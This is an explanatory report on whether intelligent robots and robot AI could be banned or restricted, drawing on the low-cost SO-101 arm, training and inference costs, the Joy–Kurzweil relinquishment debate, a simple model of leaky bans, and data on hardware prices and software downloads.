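# Can advanced AI and robots be banned or restricted when the tools to build them are widely available?

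## What a ban would cover, and what it takes to build an intelligent robot

Proposals to ban or restrict intelligent robots, and the artificial intelligence (AI) that runs them, raise the practical question of whether a government could enforce such a law, as well as a moral question. Some writers argue that a free society could not enforce it, because too many people already have the motors, software and know-how. Others answer that a ban can work as long as builders still depend on something scarce, such as the advanced chips used to train the largest AI models. Another proposal would leave people free to build robots but require every robot to run on a programming language or operating system with built-in limits. Judging these ideas takes some knowledge of what an intelligent robot consists of and which part a law would regulate.

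The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes robots as physical machines that move. They take in information through sensors and exert force through actuators, such as a gripper or a turning wheel. Many have little or no intelligence. The typical factory robot repeats a fixed script, with little sensing and no learning. This section is about robots whose movements are controlled by a trained AI model, so that they can handle a cup or a doorway that no programmer described in advance.

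### One robot arm, layer by layer

The SO-101 is a low-cost tabletop robot arm that people build at home. It is the flagship robot of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. In the assembly guide, Hugging Face's *SO-101*, the builder 3D-prints the plastic parts, screws in six servo motors (one for each of five joints and one for the gripper), and runs a cable from motor to motor and on to a controller board, which plugs into an ordinary computer by USB. None of these parts is specific to intelligent machines, and the guide includes a note for people reusing motors from another robot. In the last step, the builder moves every joint through its full range so the software can match motor readings to physical positions. This calibration matters for any ban because it lets a neural network trained on one arm work on another.

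The arm's sensor data consists of images from small cameras, typically one above the table and one on the wrist, and position readings from its motors. Seeed Studio, which sells the arm as a kit, gives instructions for controlling it with a Linux PC or a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer board that fits on a robot.

A layer of control software sits between the computer and the motors. The best-known example is the Robot Operating System (ROS), which dates from 2007. Despite its name, the ROS documentation defines it as a set of open-source libraries and tools for building robot applications. TU Delft's *Welcome to ROS* explains that it runs on top of Linux, Windows or macOS and does not replace them. It handles tasks such as controlling devices and passing messages between programs. The SO-101 uses a different library, LeRobot, which connects directly to the software of two makers of cheap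 motors. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) presents the library as a single package for everything from motor control to training. Builders can therefore choose between libraries or, since the code is open, rewrite them. Any law that required a particular robot operating system would have to deal with these substitutes.

The layer above the control software is the trained model, which roboticists call a policy. It is a neural network that receives camera images and joint positions and outputs the next movements. It may run on the computer beside the arm or on a distant server. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference* describes the remote setup. The arm's computer streams its observations over a network and gets back a batch of movements, up to fifty at a time by default. The arm works through one batch while the server computes the next. The user chooses the server by typing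 its network address, and the server could be in the next room or in another country.

A humanoid has the same layers but more joints. For its tests, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis simulated a version of the Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in the head.

### Training, inference and weights

Making a policy with Hugging Face's *LeRobot* takes four stages: teleoperate, record, train, and deploy. Suppose the owner wants the arm to put a red brick in a bowl. The owner moves a second "leader" arm by hand, the SO-101 copies the motion, and the computer records video and joint positions. Fifty demonstrations of thirty seconds each, at thirty images a second, make 45,000 frames. Training turns these frames into a policy. In each training step, the program feeds the network a few frames, compares the movements it outputs with the person's,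 and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference. With eight frames per step and five passes over the data, training takes about 28,000 steps. Hugging Face's *Compute HW Guide for LeRobot Training* estimates that this would take thirty to sixty minutes on one consumer graphics card, give or take 50%.

The adjusted numbers are the model's weights. ACT, the small policy in this example, has 52 million of them, which at four bytes each fill about 208 megabytes. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can give a robot the skill. However, Cadene and colleagues note that ACT handles a single task and needs retraining whenever the conditions change. Larger policies called vision-language-action models also accept a written instruction, so one model can do many tasks. Two that work with the SO-101 are SmolVLA, with 450 million weights, and π0, with 3.5 billion. Training π0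 on the fifty demonstrations takes four to eight hours on a single data-centre chip.

All of this takes far less computation than training the most advanced AI models. OpenAI trained its general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors at a data centre in Texas, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A "compute threshold", meaning a legal limit on the number of calculations that may go into training a model, could restrict a run of that size without affecting the brick-and-bowl policy. A statute that restricted "training" without setting a threshold would cover both.

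Cadene and colleagues timed inference, which means running the finished model, on several machines. ACT took about 5 milliseconds per prediction on a high-end consumer graphics card and 182 milliseconds on the main processor of a 2021 laptop. The larger π0 took about 200 milliseconds on the graphics card and never finished within the five-second limit on the laptop. Hardware therefore still matters for the bigger robot models, but a good gaming computer can run them.

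An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. With the commands in Hugging Face's *Cheat sheet*, the user types the model's name and the program downloads the file, either to run it or to train it further on new demonstrations. After that, the file works offline without the publisher's involvement, and the user can copy it or retrain it for a purpose the publisher would have refused.

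A closed model stays under its developer's control to varying degrees. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 family, developers can use the reasoning model, which plans tasks, through Google's online service, but only early-access partners get the model that produces motor commands and a compact version that runs on the robot itself, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). Google has shown the compact version working on the SO-101. The successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, runs on cloud servers and has gone only to partners, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. A company that runs the model on its own servers can turn a customer away or cut one off later. That control, and the small number of such companies, make this the most convenient layer for a regulator.

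The remote layer has also blurred the line between robot models and other AI. GPT-6 Astra is a general model of the kind people use to write code and fill in spreadsheets, but users connected it to robot arms soon after its release in September 2026. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes an SO-101 arm painting the Golden Gate Bridge under Astra's control. In a simpler test, the model got a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Astra chose where the gripper should go, and conventional software worked out the joint angles. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* adds that the model pauses for seconds between movements and is far too large to run on the robot, so a robot would probably still need a small local model in case the connection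 fails.

Results with humanoids are similar. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general language models each had five practice episodes per task with a simulated G1 humanoid and could keep only the notes and code they had written. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, then succeeded in 61 of 100 new episodes. It played every melody correctly on a toy piano, but no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine. The results are uneven, and some of the tests took place only in simulation, but they show why a ban on "robot AI" would be hard to define. A ban that covered only models built for robots would miss Astra, while one broad enough to include Astra would also cover a great deal of office software.

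### What a law could forbid

A legislature could thus ban intelligent robots at any of six layers, and the effect on the owner of an SO-101 would depend on which layer it chose.

| Layer | What a ban there would forbid | What would carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Body and motors | Printing the parts, or buying small servo motors | Work on the models, in simulation or on other machines |
| Sensors | In effect, small digital cameras | Robots that repeat a script without seeing |
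| Computer | Fast graphics cards or robot boards | Small policies that run on a laptop |
| Control software | Libraries without official approval | Old copies and home-made replacements |
| Trained model | Making, sharing or running certain weights | Scripted robots, and any copies that escape detection |
| Remote service | Supplying a large model to robot owners | Arms that run a local model |

The lower layers consist of general-purpose goods, so a ban on them would affect products like printers and webcams long before it affected intelligent machines. The upper layers are more specific to intelligence, but one of them is a file, which is easy to hide.

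A legislature also has to choose which act to forbid. A ban on research would reach the classroom. Brown University's *Getting Started with SO 101* sets out exercises for a course in which students assemble a robot arm and can earn extra credit by training a policy for it. Writers on the subject call a decision not to develop a technology "relinquishment", which is broad if it covers a whole field and fine-grained if it covers only specified designs. Violations of a ban on training would be hard to detect when the training takes an hour on a home computer, and much easier to detect when it fills a data centre. A ban on publication would have to stop a model from being uploaded in the first place, because a single upload can put it in thousands of hands and no later order can recall it.

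Regulators can enforce rules on manufacture and sale at factories and shops, which they can locate. Such rules suit a finished humanoid better than the SO-101 arm, because the arm's owner builds it and buys little except motors and electronics. To enforce a ban on possession, the state would have to look inside homes. A ban on certain uses would leave the arm legal but forbid, for example, mounting a weapon on it or running it unsupervised near children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lawmakers are likely to end up writing many of their rules for particular applications or techniques, not for all of AI and robotics at once.

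Restrictions also differ in form. A ban would forbid someone from running π0 on an arm in a shared kitchen. A licence would allow it once an authority had given permission and set conditions, so the authority would also know who the users are. A built-in constraint places the limit inside the machine or its software and requires nothing of the owner. Google already does this voluntarily. Parada reports that the Gemini reasoning model can bring a robot to a safe stop when a person comes too close. The law can also require such constraints. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill mentioned in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Clears Robot Checks*, would oblige developers to be able to throttle or shut down the systems it covers. The most ambitious version is a mandated language, meaning a programming language or robot operating system that builders must use because it contains the limits.

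Liability applies only after harm is done. The person in the kitchen may run what they like, but has to pay damages if the arm scalds a flatmate. This is the least restrictive of the four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people who work on policy tend to underestimate how much existing rules such as product liability already cover. It also says that a claimant has to identify the responsible party, prove the act and perhaps the intent, find a court that accepts the case, and get the judgment enforced. If the robot's body came from a home printer, its weights from an anonymous upload and its computing from a server abroad, the claim could fail at the first step.

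### Preventing a capability, or delaying it

Much of the disagreement about bans comes from confusing whether a restriction can prevent a capability from existing anywhere with whether it can make the capability rarer, later or safer. Prevention fails if even one builder in one country succeeds, and it is already too late to prevent robots that can put bricks in bowls. But a restriction that can't prevent a capability may still delay it to some degree. A law against publishing new robot models could not withdraw π0, because copies have already been distributed, but it might slow the arrival of something better in people's homes.

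Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* observes that a robot that can do a task once is much easier to make than one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years. A restriction might therefore keep reliable robots off the market, even if hobbyists could still build less reliable ones.

How useful a delay is depends on the harm a ban is meant to prevent. If the danger is robots injuring people at home, the harm grows roughly with the number of robots, so halving that number does perhaps half as much good as a perfect ban. If the danger is a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds human ability across most fields, a single system might be enough to cause the harm, so a delay helps only to the extent that people use the extra time well.

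Several kinds of evidence bear on the two questions. Reasoning about free societies can expose the assumptions behind a claim that bans are impossible, but it can't show that those assumptions are true. Data on prices, downloads and hardware show how many people a law would have to reach. Models of chip controls estimate how long limiting the supply of chips would delay large training runs, though the estimates depend on the starting figures. Earlier bans show what governments have managed with other technologies, but not how closely robots resemble them. Formal methods can prove that a program obeys a rule, provided the rule and the machine's model of the world are correct. Tests in laboratories and on shipped products show whether built-in limits still work when people try to get round them. Statutes and court rulings show what legislatures have forbidden so far and what constitutions let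 them forbid. Opinion polls measure how much public support a restriction would start with, not whether it would work.

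## The argument that a free society cannot stop intelligent robots from spreading

The argument that a free society could not keep intelligent robots from spreading took shape in a dispute that began in April 2000, when Wired magazine published Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy was cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had earlier written software that grew into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. Despite this background, he called on people to stop developing some of the most promising technologies of the new century, including robotics. His critics replied that nobody could enforce such a halt, and one of their main premises came from Joy's essay.

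### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy compared genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms and molecules) with the weapons of mass destruction of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear bomb required, at least for a time, closely guarded information and raw materials that were practically impossible to get. Biological and chemical weapons programmes also tended to be large. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, not rare materials or big facilities, so individuals and small groups could do damage that once took a state.

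Joy thought two other features made this worse. A robot that can build copies of itself can become many, while a bomb explodes only once. Companies were also doing most of the work, competing for profit, whereas governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories. He expected computers to be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030, and thought it would then be a small step to robots that make evolved copies of themselves.

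Joy considered defensive shields and moving to other planets before he settled on relinquishment, which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He thought shields would have side effects at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against, and that colonists might take the problem with them. He did not list the designs or experiments he wanted people to give up. His critics took him to mean whole fields, and much of the quarrel was about how broad a ban would have to be.

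Joy knew that someone would have to check compliance. He thought this was difficult but solvable, and pointed to the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as a start. He argued that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. In 1945 the two were reasonably easy to separate, and inspectors could measure the radioactivity from a bomb test. The new technologies have no such clear line between military and commercial use. Joy concluded that inspectors would need a regime like the one for biological weapons, but "on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as buildings. Companies would want new protection for their trade secrets in return. Scientists would have to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even at great personal sacrifice. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy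 and freedom of action.

The home-built SO-101 arm shows how poorly robots satisfy Joy's rule. A student who trains the arm to pick up a brick uses the same motors, software library and graphics card as someone who trains it to do something forbidden. An inspector would have to look at the training demonstrations or run the finished policy to tell the two uses apart.

Joy never fully resolved a tension in his essay. If knowledge alone is enough to build the machines, more people can cause harm, which made relinquishment seem urgent to him. But relinquishment is then also hard to enforce, because inspectors have no mine or refinery to watch.

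### Kurzweil, More and Merkle reply

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, agreed with him that the dangers were real. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) described defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible, but he opposed relinquishing broad fields. He argued that nanotechnology results from a general trend towards smaller devices, which many projects pursue for different reasons, so there is no central programme to shut down. A ban on the whole field would drive the work underground, where neither ethics nor regulation would restrain it. "Less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would then have a monopoly on the expertise.

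Kurzweil did support fine-grained relinquishment. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that researchers should not build physical machines that can replicate in a natural environment. He also mentioned a ban on self-replicating machines that carry their own replication instructions, so that they would have to get the instructions from a secure central server. A rough equivalent for robots would forbid a machine that can assemble and program another one unaided, but allow ordinary robot arms. Rules like these restrict researchers much less than a broad ban would, since researchers can still do nearly all of their work.

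Kurzweil offered computer viruses as evidence that society can cope with harmful technology that gets past restrictions. When viruses appeared, people feared they would destroy computer networks, but antivirus defences limited the damage, which he put at less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and networks. He did not show how he arrived at that figure. He admitted that viruses are rarely deadly, and argued that people would respond far more vigorously to a deadly threat. The example is encouraging about defence, but it offers little support for any ban, even a fine-grained one, because people kept writing viruses.

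The harshest reply was *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), an essay by the philosopher Max More from the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist think tank whose members wanted to use technology to overcome human limits. More thought worldwide relinquishment had practically no chance, because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered both great benefits and military power. He noted that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though those are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. Coercive enforcement, he argued, would turn the idea "from utopian fantasy to frightening dystopia".

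That last charge became an important part of the case against bans, but More hardly argued for it here. He mentioned that earlier attempts to limit knowledge used book burning and state control of science, but left the full argument about authoritarian control for a separate response. He therefore didn't show how much coercion a ban would need, or whether a narrower ban would need less.

More spent longer on what would happen if only some people complied. He thought even fine-grained rules would work only piecemeal, because less cautious developers would ignore them. If open societies gave up a technology and others did not, the open societies would have disarmed themselves. He therefore wanted them to develop the technology faster while also working on defences. He also objected on moral grounds, because relinquishment would withhold treatments from people who are ill now. He said he would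 not necessarily choose it even if it improved humanity's odds of survival.

Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist who advised the Foresight Institute, argued that partial compliance would defeat a ban. The institute's *Merkle to ACM* quotes him from an interview with Ubiquity, a publication of the Association for Computing Machinery. Relinquishment "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all", he said. If it is 99.99% effective, the 0.01% who ignore it will be the ones who develop the technology. Merkle was claiming both that an imperfect ban doesn't prevent the technology and that it puts the technology in the worst hands. The second claim could be true even if the ban delayed the technology for a very long time.

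### Who would defy a ban

Kurzweil worried mainly about terrorists. Jamais Cascio, who had debated Joy in April 2000, argued more broadly in *Open the Future* (2004) that controls drive powerful technologies into the hands of secretive government agencies, sophisticated political movements and global corporations. His examples were the US National Security Agency, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and the agricultural company Monsanto. These groups differ enormously in money and skill, which strongly affects estimates of how soon one of them would succeed.

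Cascio proposed openness instead. If everyone can read the plans, some people will misuse them, but many more can look for flaws and prepare defences, as programmers do with open-source software. This works best where a repair is as easy to distribute as an attack. Programmers can send a software patch to millions of computers, while a defence against a physical robot may need factories and several years, during which attackers can use the published plans.

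The idea that competition would defeat any ban predates Joy. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would soon create intelligence greater than their own, after which events would move too fast for anyone to foresee. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law or custom forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

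Vinge applied the same reasoning to rules built into the machines. He thought rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so human competition would favour machines without them. If he was right, a mandated robot language with built-in limits would have the same enforcement problem as a ban, because builders would gain by avoiding it.

Vinge's argument depends on the advantage of defying a ban being larger than the penalty. Companies often pass up profitable activities because the fines, or the loss of customers and staff, would cost them more. States are harder to deter because no authority above them can reliably punish them. Cascio's main argument was that governments would fear a rival's lead more than the technology, whatever treaties they had signed. This is probably the strongest form of Vinge's point, but it has little bearing on whether a hobbyist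 or a startup would defy a national law.

The philosopher and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord criticised Joy on different grounds. Bringsjord (2006) described Joy as a pessimist who held that nobody could ensure that robots behave ethically. Two years later Bringsjord answered Joy at length, and Simon (2020), in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, summarises the argument. PERI, a robot in Bringsjord's laboratory, could hold on to a ball representing the Earth or drop it, and the people controlling PERI decided which. In a second demonstration, PERI followed a program that deduced from a set of rules which action was advisable, but people had written that program. Adding a random element would not give the robot a choice either, because chance would then determine what it did. Bringsjord concluded that people should fear what some humans may do with robots, but need not fear the robots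 themselves.

Simon also reports the philosopher John Sullins's reply that humans would not be moral agents by Bringsjord's standard either, because upbringing and culture shape their beliefs and goals. For someone writing a law, whether PERI has free will probably matters less than whether its builder can predict what it will do. PERI's builders wrote its rules, but a trained policy like the SO-101's has no written rules, so its builders cannot predict its behaviour by reading the file.

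Even if Bringsjord was right, he answered only part of Joy's essay. Joy feared that robots might replace humanity, but also that knowledge would give "extreme individuals" the power to cause mass destruction. The second fear remains even if robots do exactly what their owners program them to do.

### Later verdicts on outlawing AI

By 2015 the debate had moved on to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the proposals and found that most writers rejected broad relinquishment. Its section "Outlaw AGI" reports the sociologist James Hughes's argument that a ban would only move the technology to other countries. Hughes also thought the treaty against biological weapons was a bad precedent, because no country had given up peaceful biotechnology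 such as vaccine research, whereas AGI research has no clear line between its safe and dangerous parts. Joy had raised the same difficulty with verification, but Hughes used it as an argument against the ban itself.

The section "Restrict hardware" discusses Anthony Berglas's proposal to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, though according to a footnote he later stopped believing this could work. The writer Gwern Branwen made the more practical point that progress in computing depends on a small number of expensive, centralised chip factories, which regulators can find easily and nobody can build in secret. If so, Joy was wrong to think that builders of the most powerful machines would need only knowledge.

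Sotala and Yampolskiy did not consider relinquishment viable. They knew of no general, multi-use technology comparable to AGI that people had given up "for good", and saw no theoretical reason to expect it in future. "For good" is a high standard, because a ban that held for thirty years would still fail it. Sotala and Yampolskiy were more favourable to regulation. They thought it would face great difficulties too, but many technologies had come under international rules, and they considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes.

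### The argument as five premises

Put together, the case against a ban runs as follows:

1. The tools for building intelligent robots are cheap and have many other uses.
2. Nobody can recall knowledge once it is out.
3. Some builders will defy a ban.
4. Catching them would take surveillance that a free society rejects.
5. One successful defier is enough to defeat the ban.

Therefore a free society cannot stop intelligent robots from spreading.

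None of these writers sets out the argument in this form, and not all of them would accept every line. Joy supplied much of the first two premises but thought verification was possible. Kurzweil opposed broad bans but expected police to use computer-assisted surveillance against misuse of the new technologies. Merkle is the main source for the last premise.

**The tools are cheap and general.** This is an empirical premise, and it would be false if the robots a legislature worries about depended on an input that only a few suppliers can provide. A home computer is enough to train a simple policy for the SO-101, but training GPT-6 Astra took the kind of large facility that Joy thought builders would not need. The premise therefore looks true of simple robots and doubtful for the most capable models, at least while advanced chips remain scarce.

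**Nobody can recall knowledge.** This premise is also empirical, and it is close to certain for a file that thousands of people have downloaded. To refute it, one would have to show that the copies become useless in practice, perhaps because builders also need unpublished data or parts that are no longer sold. But the premise covers only knowledge that has already spread, not the weights of a model that has never left its developer's servers or discoveries that nobody has made yet. Joy's proposal was largely about such future discoveries.

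**Some builders will defy a ban.** This premise is almost impossible to deny, since people break every law. But the argument works only if some of those who defy the ban can also succeed. A good counterexample would be a ban that everyone with the necessary ability obeyed for a long time, even though they stood to gain by breaking it. Such obedience is more likely if ten companies have the ability than if ten thousand hobbyists do.

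**Catching them takes surveillance that a free society rejects.** This premise combines a factual claim about how much monitoring a ban would need with a claim about values. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite several authors who think AGI would be much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons. But they add that cutting-edge research tends to require major investment, which less elaborate surveillance might detect. If inspectors could catch every serious violator by watching a few dozen large sites, the factual claim would be false. Sotala and Yampolskiy also mention a suggestion by the researcher Carl Shulman that machines could serve as inspectors and report only treaty violations, which would protect a country's other secrets.

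Measurement can't settle which kinds of surveillance a free society *should* reject, because that is a value judgement, but court rulings and opinion polls can show which kinds free societies do reject. How much surveillance people will accept probably also depends on the danger. Joy thought common sense would make people reconsider even their oldest commitments to open knowledge if the alternative was extinction. According to the survey, people were unlikely, in the politics of 2015, to support a far-reaching surveillance network because of AGI alone.

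**One successful defier is enough to defeat a ban.** This premise is false if the ban is meant to prevent injuries in the home, but it might be true of a ban on superintelligence. To refute it in a particular case, someone would have to show that the harm grows with the number of machines, or that others could contain the first one.

There is also a gap between this premise and the conclusion that robots will spread. If a hobbyist succeeds and uploads the weights, the capability can spread very quickly, but if a state succeeds and keeps the result secret, nobody else gains it. Joy's self-replicating robots would have closed this gap because they could multiply without human help. The SO-101 closes only part of it, since its owner can copy the policy in seconds but somebody still has to install six motors in every new arm.

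### How much a leaky ban achieves

The five premises imply that somebody will try to get round the ban, but they don't establish how long that person will take. Merkle's figure of 99.99% can mislead on this point. Simple arithmetic with invented numbers can illustrate the problem.

Suppose 10,000 groups are trying to build a dangerous robot, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding in any given year, whatever the others do. On average they will produce 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 successes a year, so the first should come after about four days. Now suppose a ban is 99.99% effective and stops all but one of the groups. With its 1% chance each year, the remaining group has an expected wait of 100 years. But if that group is a state with a 50% chance each year, the expected wait is only two years.

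The expected wait in years is roughly 1 divided by the product of the number of groups and each group's yearly chance.

| Groups still working | Yearly chance for each | Expected wait for first success | Chance of a success within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (no ban) | 1% | About 4 days | Practically 100% |
| 1,000 (ban stops 90%) | 1% | About 5 weeks | Practically 100% |
| 100 (ban stops 99%) | 1% | About 1 year | Practically 100% |
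| 10 (ban stops 99.9%) | 1% | About 10 years | 63% |
| 1 (ban stops 99.99%) | 1% | About 100 years | 10% |
| 1 state (ban stops 99.99%) | 50% | About 2 years | 99.9% |

Merkle's claim that such a ban "is not effective at all" is therefore wrong as a general statement. If one ordinary group remains, the ban lengthens the wait from four days to a century. He is much closer to the truth if the remaining group is a capable state. The table also partly supports his pessimism, because even a ban that stops 99% of the groups adds only about a year.

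The strength of the groups that disobey a ban therefore matters more than the number that obey it, and there are reasons to expect those that disobey to be stronger than average. The intelligence agencies Cascio mentions can ignore a law more safely than a student can, and they have better laboratories. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that if one country limits its research, others may have an incentive to speed up theirs.

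Other effects help the ban. A group in hiding can't hire openly or easily buy specialised equipment, and it can no longer read the papers that the other 9,999 groups would have published. If these obstacles halve its yearly chance of success from 1% to 0.5%, the expected wait doubles to 200 years.

A century is also an average, and it assumes that the yearly chance never changes. At a constant 1%, the lone group reaches an even chance of success after about 69 years. But the yearly chance is likely to rise as computers get cheaper and legal research in neighbouring fields continues. If it started at 1% and doubled every five years, the group would reach an even chance after about 19 years. A ban on robots that leaves all other computing alone would probably weaken in this way.

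The groups may not be independent, either. If all 10,000 lack the same crucial idea, having so many helps less than the table suggests, and the ban is delaying something that was further off anyway.

Merkle's other claim, that a ban leaves the technology to the least responsible people, needs a separate calculation. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 groups intend harm. Without a ban, the first of those should succeed after about a year. Responsible groups will have had the same kind of robot since the first week or so, giving them most of a year to prepare. If a ban stops every group except one that intends harm, the expected wait is 100 years, but nobody else will have built such a robot or practised defending against it. Which situation is better depends on how much the head start helps. More and Cascio thought that having the technology was the best way to defend against it. Joy thought defences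 would come too late or be dangerous in themselves. If he was right, the head start would help little, and the longer expected delay under a ban would be much more valuable.

The value of the delay also depends on what people lose in the meantime. In the example, the ban also stops the 9,900 groups that meant no harm, so people go without any medical or household robots those groups would have built. Because More counted every death from a curable disease as a harm of waiting, he might have considered a successful hundred-year ban worse than a failed one. Someone who thinks the robot could end human life would accept such losses even to gain a much shorter delay, if researchers could use the time to make the machines safer.

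## Measurements: how far robot-building tools have spread

The case against a ban starts from the premise that the tools for building intelligent robots are cheap and have many other uses. We can check this premise using prices, user counts and test results, and the answer differs for each layer of the robot.

Rufus Terrill, an Atlanta bar owner, built a robot from an electric scooter, a meat smoker and a water cannon to keep vagrants away from his pub. In *When DIY Robots Invade*, Nourbakhsh, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that cheap tools would lead to "millions of Terrills" over the next couple of decades, each making human-sized machines for a private purpose. Terrill steered his robot by remote control, but a machine that steers itself also needs cameras, a computer and a trained policy, so the price of scrap parts is a poor guide to its cost.

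### What a home-built robot costs

Cadene and colleagues estimate that the parts for one SO-101 arm cost about €225 and those for a two-armed version about €550. They list ALOHA, a two-armed research robot, at about €21,000. *Hugging Face Launches the SO-101, an Upgraded Low-Cost 3D-Printable Autonomous Robot Arm* gave a lower estimate for the SO-101 at its launch, $130 without the printed pieces.

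IRVL's *Bill of materials*, a robotics laboratory's shopping list for testing policies on an SO-101 robot arm, comes to about $1,050, of which the arm is only $200. Most of the rest is for a depth camera, a light box and a standard set of objects, which make the tests repeatable. A hobbyist could do without most of this equipment.

*Cutting the Cord* (Shaw, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent budget for a complete robot that moves around without a cable. The robot is 1.2 metres high and has two SO-101 arms mounted on an IKEA utility cart with motorised wheels, a camera on a movable neck, a battery and an onboard computer.

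| Part of the robot | Items | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Intel RealSense depth camera | $333.75 |
| Motors | 17 hobby servos, wire, two driver boards | $308.90 |
| Computer | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, memory card, USB hub | $275.22 |
| Battery | Portable power station | $159.99 |
| Frame and wheels | Printing plastic, screws, cart, three wheels | $129.95 |
| Cables | Power and data | $39.46 |
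| **Total** | | **$1,247.27** |

Shaw and colleagues report a total of $1,202.28, but their sixteen line items add up to $45 more. They also leave out the 3D printer, the virtual-reality headset they used to steer the arms, any computer for training policies, and their own labour, so someone starting without any equipment would pay considerably more.

Nothing on this list is clearly a scarce input. The Jetson board comes only from Nvidia, but a laptop can do its job if the robot stays plugged in. XLeRobot, the open design that Shaw and colleagues started from, works that way and costs about $660. Its documentation lists a $30 two-lens camera as an alternative to a $220 depth camera. With the cheaper camera, the robot in the table would cost less than $950, although its mapping software would have to work without depth images. The tools to build robots at this level are therefore widely available,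 and a government that wanted to block the hardware would have to control ordinary goods such as camping batteries and kitchen carts.

The finished machine can lift about a kilogram and reach 40 centimetres. In 75 attempts to pick up and move five objects, including a plastic apple and a power drill, the gripper failed once. On the onboard computer, the small ACT policy could plan new movements up to 28 times a second, while the larger SmolVLA could do so only 1.4 times a second.

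Buying the parts didn't guarantee a working robot. In all five trials in which Shaw and colleagues ran several motors at once on the original wiring, the voltage collapsed and the machine needed restarting. They fixed the fault by giving the arms, the wheels and the computer separate power lines. A beginner might have spent weeks on it, but anyone can now read the solution, so know-how spreads even when the parts stay the same.

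Walking robots are further behind. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Humanoid* (2026) presents an open design whose parts cost about $2,500. So far the robot is only a pair of legs, with an upper body planned, and an early policy lets it stand. Hugging Face recommends a reliable power cutoff for anyone who tries a trained policy on it.

### How many people use the software

The Robot Operating System (ROS) has by far the largest user counts. People downloaded 984 million ROS packages in 2025, 85% more than the year before, according to Open Robotics' *2025 ROS Metrics Report*. In October 2025 the downloads went to 1.3 million different internet addresses, up 56% in a year. Open Robotics' private list of companies that work with ROS had grown to 1,579 names.

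A package is a small piece of software, and according to the October figures each address downloaded about a hundred of them on average. An address may belong to a student's laptop, a whole university, or a server that reinstalls everything each night and has no connection to a robot. Open Robotics does not track its users and describes the figures as ballpark estimates. They show that ROS is far too widespread for anyone to recall, but not how many robots there are or how many have any intelligence.

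Shared recordings are better evidence of working machines, because making a recording usually requires a robot that moves. By September 2025, Cadene and colleagues had counted more than 16,000 datasets in LeRobot's format from over 2,200 contributors. More than half came from the SO-101 and its predecessor, the SO-100. Hugging Face (2026) counted 26,991 robotics datasets of all kinds on its site in 2025, up from 1,145 in 2024, making robotics its largest dataset category.

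Many of these recordings are probably first attempts. The SO-101 datasets hold 58,299 demonstrations, or about 15 per dataset, while training a good ACT policy takes around fifty. Datasets from the Franka Panda, an expensive arm common in research laboratories, average nearly 1,600 demonstrations each. Laboratories have recorded far more robot movement than hobbyists, despite making far fewer datasets.

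Download counts can overstate or understate how far a tool has spread. Hugging Face notes that automated systems inflate them, but they also miss copies that people share on memory sticks. About half the models on its site have fewer than 200 downloads each, according to Hugging Face, and interest in a new model fades after about six weeks on average. Sales of hobby servos would be a better measure of how many robot arms exist, but they would include servos used in model boats.

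The figures suggest that thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of people are building robots that learn, far fewer than Nourbakhsh's millions. XLeRobot, for instance, puts the LeRobot community at over 10,000 members. Even thousands of builders are far too many for the kind of inspection that would work on a few dozen large sites.

### Downloadable robot models

A builder with a working robot arm can download a control policy instead of training one. Memory is rarely an obstacle, since in tests by Cadene and colleagues, π0 used about 13 gigabytes on a high-end consumer graphics card and SmolVLA used less than two. The choice of models is also growing, and in July 2026 NVIDIA and Hugging Face added GR00T 1.7, an open model for humanoids, to the LeRobot library.

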